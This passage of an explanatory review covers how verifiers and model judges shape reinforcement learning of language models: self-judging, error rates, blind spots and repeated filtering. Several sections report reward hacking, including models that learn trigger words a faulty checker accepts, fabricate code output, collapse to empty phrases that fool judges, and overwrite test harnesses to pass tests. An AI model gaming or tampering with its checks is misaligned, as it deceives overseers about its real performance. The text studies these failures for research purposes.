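| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the gain must depend partly on the model. Mao and colleagues suggest that random training can make skills the model already has more usable. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. One run's score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

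The averages are far below the best results. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained only 4.5 points on average when trained on outputs from the earlier one, although one run reached 80%. A developer would need correct answers to know which run to keep, so choosing the best one still requires external verification.

### Testing claims that internal signals match verification

These explanations may each account for some of the gains, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Even so, similar scores after training with internal signals and with gold answers don't show that the two provide similar information, because both kinds of training may have activated the same existing habits or memories. This concern applies to *TTRL*'s large gain on AIME 2024, because Gupta and Joshi list that test among those contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math.

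A more convincing comparison would include runs with random and format-only rewards, problems newer than the model, and more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi recommend all of these. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

The gradient measurements in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* are less exposed to this problem. On the same outputs, updates from majority labels agreed closely with the gold update, including on the Llama models, while updates from random rewards showed almost no agreement. The paper's accuracy results are more exposed because they come from a Qwen model tested on MATH-500. The study checked the test for overlap with its own training problems, but not with Qwen3's pretraining data.

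## Using a model as the verifier

Confidence and agreement measure which answers a model already tends to give. A developer can instead show a finished solution to a language model and ask whether it is correct. This needs no answer key or test suite, and it can favour a correct answer over a more common wrong one if the judging model identifies correct solutions more reliably than the solving model produces them.

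### When checking is easier than solving

In the number puzzle Countdown, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. To make 27 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a solver may have to search up to 7,680 expressions, which cover every order of the numbers, choice of operations and placement of brackets. Checking that (5 + 7) × 2 + 3 = 27 takes three calculations.

Checking an answer to a trivia question is no easier than producing one, because a model that doesn't know the date of a battle can't tell whether a proposed date is right. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-2 models answer 3,610 factual questions and filter their own answers. Filtering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, and sometimes lowered it.

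The model must also be able to carry out the check. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% and raised its accuracy to 25.8% by filtering its own solutions. The models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing from filtering. After seeing these results, Song and colleagues suggested that the pre-training data for most models included examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku.

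### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure how much a judge adds with the generation-verification gap. For a solver f and a judge g,

gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's outputs after filtering by g − accuracy of f's outputs before filtering

The definition also covers judges that give scores, in which case the scores weight the outputs. For a yes-or-no judge on a single problem, the gap follows from the leaked-share formula:

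gap = p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

As before, p is the solver's accuracy, a and b are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, and J is Youden's index (1 − a − b). The denominator is the share of outputs the judge accepts. When p is between 0 and 1, the gap has the same sign as J.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the gap is about 45 percentage points at 50% accuracy but only 9 at 90%, where at most 10 points can be gained. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, the share of the missing accuracy that filtering recovers. At 90% accuracy, this share is 94%. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, but only for some ways of asking for a verdict. For nearly every way of asking, the smallest models had no positive gap.

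The gap is a better measure of the judge than the accuracy gained in training. Two of the models were more accurate after the first round of training than the filtered data, because fine-tuning had taught them to write answers in the required format. That improvement does not depend on the quality of the verdicts.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school-level word problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training converged on wrong answers to some questions.

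### How external each kind of judge is

| Judge | Where its verdicts come from | How external it is |
|---|---|---|
| The solver itself, with a checking prompt | The parameters that wrote the solution | Hardly, since training changes the judge along with the solver |
| A separate model | Other parameters, often with similar training text | Partly, since training leaves it fixed but it may share the solver's mistakes |
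| A verifier trained on gold outcomes | Patterns learned from solutions with known verdicts | Its training labels are external, but its verdict on a new solution is a prediction |

These categories can overlap, because developers can use gold outcomes to train the solver itself to check solutions. A frozen copy of the starting model is a borderline case. Its verdicts don't change as the solver trains, but it is identical to the solver when training begins.

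A verifier's errors may not be independent of the generator's, even if the two models have separate parameters. In the apple problem, a separate model that also overlooks the gift would approve the four solutions ending in 5 and reject the three correct ones. Its J would be −0.8, the same as the majority label's.

### How often judges are wrong

A language model can be a poor judge of solutions. In one example, Cai and colleagues gave a model 500 solutions to MATH-500 problems, and it accepted 168 wrong solutions and rejected 81 correct ones. They report these errors as 33.6% and 16.2% of all 500 solutions, so the model's false-positive and false-negative rates were higher. Their rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of all solutions, so its false-negative rate was also higher than that figure.

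The paper doesn't give the number of correct solutions, but its counts show that there were at least 81. At most 419 of the 500 solutions were therefore wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones. By the same reasoning, it rejected at least 24% of the correct ones. Its verdicts were right on 251 solutions, about as often as a coin toss would be. J was at most 0.035, whatever the solver's accuracy.

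Other judges make the opposite mistake and reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct solutions and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. At those rates, 38% of accepted solutions would be wrong if the solver were right 5% of the time. Researchers made the wrong solutions in that test by corrupting correct ones, and a solver's natural errors may be harder to spot.

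Some judges approve responses with no content at all. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that submitted single symbols and generic opening phrases in place of solutions. The average rates of approval were:

| Judge | Contentless responses approved |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

The worst case reached 95.1%, and larger judges were not reliably safer. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. In the same study, training a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong reduced such approvals to 0.1%. A solver trained against that judge might still find other weaknesses, but the study didn't test this.

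### Why judges add less as solvers improve

*Variation in Verification* found that a judge caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak solver and 17% from a strong one. This decline also reduces the gap. Suppose the weak solver is right 30% of the time and the strong one 70%, and the judge accepts every correct solution. Filtering raises the weak solver's accuracy to 57%, a gap of 27 points, and the strong solver's to 74%, a gap of 4 points.

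Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from that of problem difficulty, using problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A stronger solver mainly made wrong solutions harder to catch. Judges had more trouble recognising correct solutions when problems were harder, and rejected 49.0% of them in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong solutions they caught, so rejecting correct solutions to hard problems is a separate weakness from missing a strong solver's errors.

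A stronger judge helps only in some cases. In the same experiments, a judge's own problem-solving ability was most closely related to how well it judged solutions at medium difficulty. Extra ability made little difference on easy problems and helped on hard ones only above a certain level. With strong solvers, GPT-4o sometimes offered no advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved accuracy much.

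Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the solver and the judge separately. The gap grew as the judge got larger and shrank as the solver got larger. A self-judging loop changes both at once, so it can continue only if the model's checking keeps pace with its solving.

### How self-judging drifts to "always yes"

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions such as word limits and required formats. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward depended on how many items a model acting as judge marked as satisfied. They measured progress on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check exactly.

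When the model judged its own responses and training updated its answering and judging together, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the judge comes to approve nearly every response on nearly every item.

A model that judges its own responses shares the priors that produced them, so it is most likely to overrate the responses it writes most readily. It can therefore look accurate on a fixed test set and still be too lenient with its own current responses. Song and colleagues found a similar leniency before any training. When they asked models to score their own solutions from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

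The other cause is that the solver and the judge share one set of weights. For a yes-or-no judge, the average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the solver's accuracy is p = 0.4, and the judge has a false-positive rate of a = 0.3 and a false-negative rate of b = 0.1. The average reward is then 0.54. Raising p to 0.5 would increase it to 0.60, but so would raising a to 0.4. If the judge is a separate model, a and b can change only when the solver writes different kinds of responses. If the two share weights, an update that trains the solver can also make the judge more lenient.

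The formula also shows that leniency raises the reward most when accuracy is low. A small rise in accuracy increases the reward by J times that rise, while an equal rise in the false-positive rate increases it by 1 − p times the rise. With this judge, both factors are 0.6 at 40% accuracy. At 5% accuracy, the factor for accuracy is still 0.6 but the factor for the false-positive rate is 0.95, so approving more wrong responses increases the reward more than writing more correct ones.

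When a judge approves every response, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. That alone would stop progress but wouldn't lower accuracy. Most of the 19-point fall therefore probably happened earlier, while the remaining differences in reward still favoured some poor responses.

Runs with other judges help separate the two causes.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
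| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, updated with the solver | 400 | 55.1% |
| The starting model, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.2% |

The fixed starting model had the solver's initial priors but didn't change during training. As a judge, it produced no gain and no loss, which suggests that shared priors removed the benefit and shared weights caused the harm. The comparison is rough because the runs had different lengths. The two separate, stronger judges produced most of the gain that the exact program produced. Much of the remaining difference came from imperfect checklists. When GPT-OSS-120B used the true instructions as its checklist, accuracy reached 86.6%.

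Dash and colleagues then added safeguards to self-judging. They trained the model to judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses where repeated verdicts largely agreed. They also penalised "yes" verdicts on items in responses that had failed the checklist as a whole, and took eight verdicts per item. Accuracy reached 77.0%, about 3 points higher than at the start. The known labels are external verification, so the result doesn't show that a model can stabilise itself unaided. The runs lasted only 100 steps, too few to show whether the safeguards would have held until step 400.

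### Why Countdown may be different

He et al. found no such collapse when a model judged its own Countdown solutions. Accuracy kept improving, while the internal signals they tested elsewhere eventually failed. They attribute the difference to Countdown solutions being easier to check than to find.

IFEval's instructions are objective too, so objective rules can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the results differ because a model can add a few numbers more reliably than it can count the words in a long response. If the arithmetic leads to a clear verdict, the judge becomes lenient only after an update damages the model's arithmetic. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different models and training methods.

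He and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Countdown is a single kind of puzzle, and a short program could check the answers in place of the model. Self-judging would be more useful for tasks without such a program, but the model's verdicts on those tasks are harder to trust.

### Training a model to check

If checking doesn't improve by itself, developers can train it directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this in four steps:

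1. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem.
2. A rule-based checker labels each solution by comparing its answer with the gold answer.
3. The researchers discard malformed solutions and problems with no correct solution, then select equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
4. The model judges the selected solutions and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.

The equal numbers matter because a judge that always said "yes" would be right only half the time. The reward also comes from the gold label, so the model can't raise it by becoming more lenient.

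Chen and colleagues trained three models for 1,000 steps in this way, and trained the same models for 1,000 steps to solve problems. They then measured how often each version correctly judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
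| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The paper concludes that training a model to solve problems doesn't improve its ability to check solutions. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest model's checking improved nearly as much from training on solving as from training on checking. The figures also combine two kinds of error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, so a judge could score better by rejecting more solutions without becoming better at recognising correct ones.

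Training models to check solutions also made them better at solving problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, models trained only on verdicts averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained to solve. The largest verdict-trained model wrote about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Both methods took their labels from gold answers, so training on verdicts uses external verification differently but does not replace it. The training left out problems with no correct solution, so the model never practised on those where a judge would be most useful.

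### Whether a panel of judges helps

A majority of nine judges would be right 98% of the time if each were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent. If they all made the same errors, the panel would be no better than one judge.

The evidence is closer to the second case. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges based on leading models carried only about two effective votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is

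n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes. The study may define effective votes differently, but any measure of this kind levels off when judges share errors.

More elaborate ways of combining the verdicts recovered at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Another study that Gupta and Joshi describe had more success with a method that accounts for influences shared by several judges. The method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the contentless responses that fool judges. Neither study used its panel as a reward in training.

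Requiring every judge to approve can keep out more wrong solutions than a majority vote can. Suppose two judges each accept 30% of wrong solutions and reject 10% of correct ones. For a solver with 20% accuracy, 57% of the solutions that one judge accepts are wrong. If the judges' errors are independent and both must approve, the share falls to 31%, but together they reject 19% of correct solutions. If they make identical errors, the share stays at 57%.

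Even a single model can give partly different verdicts depending on how it is asked. Song and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model judge solutions in three ways: by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", by a reasoned yes or no, and by a reasoned score. Each method alone produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only solutions that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. The three checks made partly different errors, but combining them cannot catch a mistake the model makes however it is asked.

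## Whether verifiers move the bias to their own blind spots

One objection to external verification is that it only replaces the model's errors with the verifier's. The argument has three steps:

1. Every verifier regularly accepts some kinds of wrong output, which are its blind spots.
2. Training makes accepted outputs more likely, whether or not they are correct.
3. After enough rounds, the model therefore makes the verifier's errors in place of its own.

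The first step holds even for strict verifiers. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, including statements that are trivial to prove because they have no real content. The other two steps depend on how often the verifier accepts each kind of output and how easily the model can produce it.

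### How a blind spot can overtake correct outputs

Suppose that 50% of a model's outputs on a problem are correct and 1% fall into a blind spot. The verifier accepts 95% of the correct outputs, all of the blind-spot outputs and nothing else. If training reproduces the accepted mix exactly, the ratio of blind-spot outputs to correct ones starts at 1 to 50 and grows by a factor of 1/0.95 per round. The blind spot overtakes the correct outputs when

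(1/0.95)ⁿ > 50

This first happens after 77 rounds.

| Round | Correct outputs | Blind-spot outputs | Blind-spot outputs if the verifier accepts every correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 79.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |
| 77 | 49.1% | 50.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 22.8% | 77.2% | 2.0% |

After the first round, the share of blind-spot outputs grows only because the verifier wrongly rejects some correct outputs. If it accepted every correct output, the ratio of blind-spot to correct outputs would stay at 1 to 50. With a false-negative rate of 10%, blind-spot outputs would outnumber correct ones after 38 rounds, and with 1%, after 390. Their share would shrink if the verifier rejected them at a higher rate than correct outputs. In this example, rejecting 6% of them would be enough.

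The calculation of seventy-seven full rounds assumes that the model can repeat a correct output. On a new problem it can only repeat a method, such as adding the numbers one at a time, and the method sometimes fails. Each failure lowers the method's acceptance rate, just as a false negative would. The danger may therefore be less remote than it looks, even though ReST-EM ran only three rounds in mathematics.

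Suppose the usual method succeeds 20% of the time, while 1% of outputs use a trick that the verifier accepts on every problem. If the usual method doesn't improve, the ratio of trick outputs to usual ones grows fivefold each round, and the trick becomes more common after three rounds, even if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The trick's spread may therefore depend on whether the model finds it before getting good at the task.

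### Random errors mostly slow training

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. Random errors create no blind spot, because every kind of wrong output has the same chance of passing.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts with fixed probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows its accuracy on that set after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting.

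| Youden's index (J) | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, with J affecting only how quickly it gets there. The experiment was too short to confirm this, and the noisy runs all ended below the clean one. The prediction assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so extra steps wouldn't close the gap.

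False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The earlier equation, which divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards, could explain this. At 12.8% accuracy, the standard deviation is about 0.44 in the run with false positives and 0.19 in the run with false negatives, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false negatives.

The theory also predicts that when J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer and those that remain spread more evenly over the different kinds of mistake. The relocation argument predicts instead that the remaining errors will concentrate on the mistakes that the verifier accepts.

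### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b, the training algorithm can compensate for random errors. The backward correction by Cai and colleagues replaces each reward r with

(r − a)/(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, an accepted output receives a reward of about 1.12 and a rejected one about −0.06. The average reward over the verifier's errors is exactly 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. When J is close to zero, the correction divides by a very small number, which makes the updates erratic.

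Their forward correction needs only b. It weights accepted outputs by b and rejected ones by b − 1, or 0.10 and −0.90 in this example. The weights average zero for correct outputs and −J for wrong ones, so training works by pushing the model away from wrong outputs. Both corrections must come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

Cai and colleagues tested the corrections with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong outputs and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the output's format. Without correction, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both formats. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

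The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated b during training by sending a sample of the checker's rejections to a small language model. Using the small model's verdicts together with the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on four models.

Neither correction can remove a blind spot, because both treat all accepted outputs alike. In the example with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the backward correction would give a blind-spot output the same reward of 1.12 as a correct one.

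### When the model can learn to trigger an error

A systematic error depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding deliberate faults to an exact checker. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Every step used new problems, so the models couldn't memorise answers.

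| Fault in the checker | Accuracy of Qwen | Accuracy of OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
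| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" fault, Qwen ended at 0.6%, well below where it had started, whereas it reached 85.6% with an exact checker. With the "Certainly" fault, it improved but stopped at 64.3%. The same three outcomes (slower learning, an early plateau and collapse) appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and then usually solved the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

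The checker with the "python" fault never rejected a correct answer, so J never fell below zero. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, accuracy could at worst have stalled. But the equation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all wrong outputs pass equally often and treats each problem separately. Here, as in the three-round example, the model learned one trick that worked on every problem.

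The initial false-positive rate also predicted the final results poorly. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors only above or only below the right answer, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the final results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. Xin found a similar tolerance in a widely available checker, which accepts numbers within 0.01% of the gold answer. When Egashira and colleagues tried that tolerance on an instruction-tuned model, its accuracy plateaued, and every wider tolerance they tried led to collapse.

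Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both still learned to add, though more slowly, and these workarounds did not reduce their accuracy.

The 77-round example suggests that false negatives should also help blind spots grow, but the experiments give only limited support for this. Adding the format-based false negatives to the faults that accept wrong answers hardly changed the outcomes. Combining the rejection of English with the "Certainly" fault made OLMo collapse completely. In Qwen, the same combination prevented the plateau, because a model that answers in Chinese doesn't write "Certainly".

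### Which blind spots a model exploits

Egashira and colleagues propose two factors to predict the outcome: how often the trigger appears in the model's outputs before training, and whether outputs that contain it tend to be correct. They measure the second factor with the conditional advantage,

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain trigger t

where A* is the GRPO advantage an output would receive from an exact checker. In the apple problem, correct solutions had an advantage of 1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong solution would have a conditional advantage of 0.26, and a phrase that appears only in wrong solutions would have −0.77.

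They tested the idea on OLMo with dozens of three-word phrases, running a separate training run for each phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
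| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear in correct work led to a plateau. Once nearly every output contained the phrase and earned the full reward, the model had little left to learn from. "Reason step by" tended to appear in failed work and was common enough to spread to most outputs, and the model began repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was equally unhelpful but rarer, and the model learned to solve the sums without it, doing about as well as with an exact checker.

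The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, and their initial frequencies differed by only a factor of about two. A small difference can therefore separate a harmless blind spot from collapse, but with one run per phrase, the position of the boundary is uncertain.

A blind spot also affects training only if the model produces outputs that trigger it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker's fault of accepting "python" outputs had no effect on it. The fault did much less harm when it was inconsistent. When the checker accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally.

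Occasional steps with an exact checker also helped. One such step in every ten was enough for learning to slow rather than plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse took one in every two. In most of these runs, the models kept writing the trigger, so the faulty checker gave every output the same reward. Identical rewards produce no update, so nearly all the useful signal came from the exact checker.

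### Wrong labels that match the model's own errors

The injected triggers were arbitrary words. A model should more easily reach a blind spot that matches a mistake it already makes. Zhu and Kang (2026) created such blind spots in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by replacing gold answers with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given.

They started from the incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards* and removed those that were actually correct, which left 12,769 problems. Training on these labels gave lower accuracy than training on gold answers, by 9.0 percentage points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than rewarding the model for putting the answer in the required format.

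The harm grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With only wrong labels, the trained model did better than the starting model on the first attempt but up to 6.1 points worse when allowed several attempts. Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a "confirmation bias loop", in which training on the labels rewards mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

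These labels are in an answer key that doesn't change during training, so they have the form of external verification. But they came from the same model that then trained on them. The harm was gradual and much less severe than the "python" collapse, probably because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't help on the next, so the model had no single trick to learn.

Noise correction didn't help. With half the labels wrong, the best of five modified algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO and still scored more than 3 points lower than training on gold answers did. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even when it was given the true error rates. It assumes that every correct output has the same chance of rejection, but a wrong label rejects all the correct answers to its own problem and none of those to other problems.

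Human mistakes in training data can also make models less accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected the faulty entries in a sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Exploits of real verifiers

Models have also exploited blind spots that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether the rule gives the right label for each example. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run with this checker, the reward and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps.

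Language models acting as judges have failed in a similar way. One judge approved empty phrases, and about 94% of the outputs from the model trained with it became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs in mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

The most direct exploit is to change the verifier. In some programming environments, the model can overwrite the test harness, the code that runs the tests and reports the result. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to overwrite it through reinforcement learning alone, and that these models' true performance stopped improving. In another experiment, researchers first fine-tuned six models on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

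A further study found that early attempts at tampering failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. Tampering succeeded most readily when the model earned few rewards by solving the tasks, which fits the idea that learning the task competes with finding the trick. By contrast, the weak MBPP tests let some wrong programs through, but no single trick worked across them, and the share of wrong programs they accepted did not grow.

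### What repeated filtering converges to

Research on "model collapse", the decline of models that train repeatedly on their own outputs, gives a more general account of the effects of filtering. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained arithmetic models on the outputs of an earlier model. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the earlier model had trained on, was still worse than the earlier model. When an exact verifier selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

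Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens over many rounds when the verifier is imperfect. They use linear regression, in which a model estimates an unknown set of numbers θ* from data of the form

y = x·θ* + noise

The verifier has its own belief about these numbers, θ_c, which may be slightly wrong. In each round, the model generates data from its current estimate, the verifier keeps the points that are close to what θ_c predicts, and the model makes a new estimate from those points alone. A point passes if

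|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how selective the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise.

Filtering makes the estimates less variable but pulls them towards the verifier's belief. In the long run, the model's estimate converges to θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". Making the verifier stricter or looser changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

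Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 7. As the model's estimate moves from 7 to 11, its error falls from 3 to 0 and then rises to 1. A developer who stopped after a few rounds would see only improvement. If the model started at 15, its error would fall from 5 to 1 without ever rising.

Within this model, the relocation argument is right that the verifier's error replaces the language model's own. But this reduces the error whenever the verifier is closer to the truth than the language model was. In both examples, the error falls from its starting value of 3 or 5 to 1. If the verifier has no bias, the estimate converges to the truth.

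The result doesn't transfer directly to language models. In the regression, the estimate can move smoothly to any value, including θ_c. A language model can learn only from outputs it produces, and it may never produce those in a particular blind spot, just as the instruction-tuned model never wrote "python". RLVR also scores outputs without measuring how close they are to a central belief, so a verifier can have several separate blind spots.

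### Finding and repairing blind spots

If a verifier doesn't change during training, its blind spots don't either, so a developer can look for them in advance. Xin's method of rewriting gold answers can also be used to find them. If a rewrite changes an answer's meaning and the checker still accepts it, that is certainly a false positive, and no human or other model has to judge it. The method finds only the kinds of error that someone thinks to test for.

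Sampling the untrained model, as in the MBPP experiment, can reveal other triggers, but finding rare ones takes large samples. If 1% of outputs contain a trigger, a sample of 16 outputs will include one only 15% of the time, while a sample of 500 will include one more than 99% of the time.

Some repairs take little work or money. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites in the MBPP experiment removed about half of the expected false positives. In another audit, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. On tasks where models use software tools, tighter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

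Repairing a judge is harder, because a new weakness can replace the old one. Fine-tuning judges on the empty phrases they had wrongly approved prevented all eight collapses that researchers had seen in two sets of problems. A new search then found other phrases that the repaired judges approved 9% to 31% of the time.

An imperfect second verifier still offers some protection if its blind spots differ from the first's. In the 77-round example, it would only have to reject the blind-spot outputs more often than the two verifiers together reject correct ones. The experiments with an unreliable "python" fault also suggest that catching a trick half the time can be enough to stop a model from learning it. The protection depends on the second verifier's errors being independent of the first's, and language models used as judges often make the same mistakes.

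Most of these repairs have not yet been tested in training. Of the 58 studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

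## How filtering favours problems the model can already solve

Filtering with a perfect verifier still changes the mix of problems in the training data. If a model writes 10 solutions to each problem, the filter keeps about nine for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time. For a problem that it solves 1% of the time, the filter keeps an average of 0.1 solutions, and in 90% of cases it keeps none (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). On average, the easy problem supplies 90 times as many training examples as the hard one.

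| Chance of solving the problem | Average number kept from 10 attempts | Chance that none is kept | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of keeping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Almost 0% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 299 |

STaR made only one attempt at each problem per round, so it missed many problems. When STaR ran without hints, Zelikman and colleagues trained the final model on 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA training problems and 25.0% of those in GSM8K. The CommonsenseQA figure includes problems the model guessed correctly.

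### How repeated rounds widen the gap

Suppose each accepted solution multiplies the model's odds of solving that problem by 1.2, and the model again writes 10 solutions per round. With average numbers of accepted solutions, three problems develop as follows:

| Round | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 71% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 14% | 1.0% |
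| 3 | 98% | 18% | 1.1% |

The gap between the easy and the hard problem grows from 49 to 97 percentage points. The gap could still close later, because the easy problem has almost nothing left to gain, but the hard problem would need more than 50 rounds to reach even 50%, and ReST-EM ran at most three.

This calculation leaves out what the model learns from other problems, which can close the gap. When GPT-J learned addition without hints, it stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter, and then it improved. Addition problems progress from easy to hard in unusually clear steps, and other subjects may lack some of the intermediate steps.

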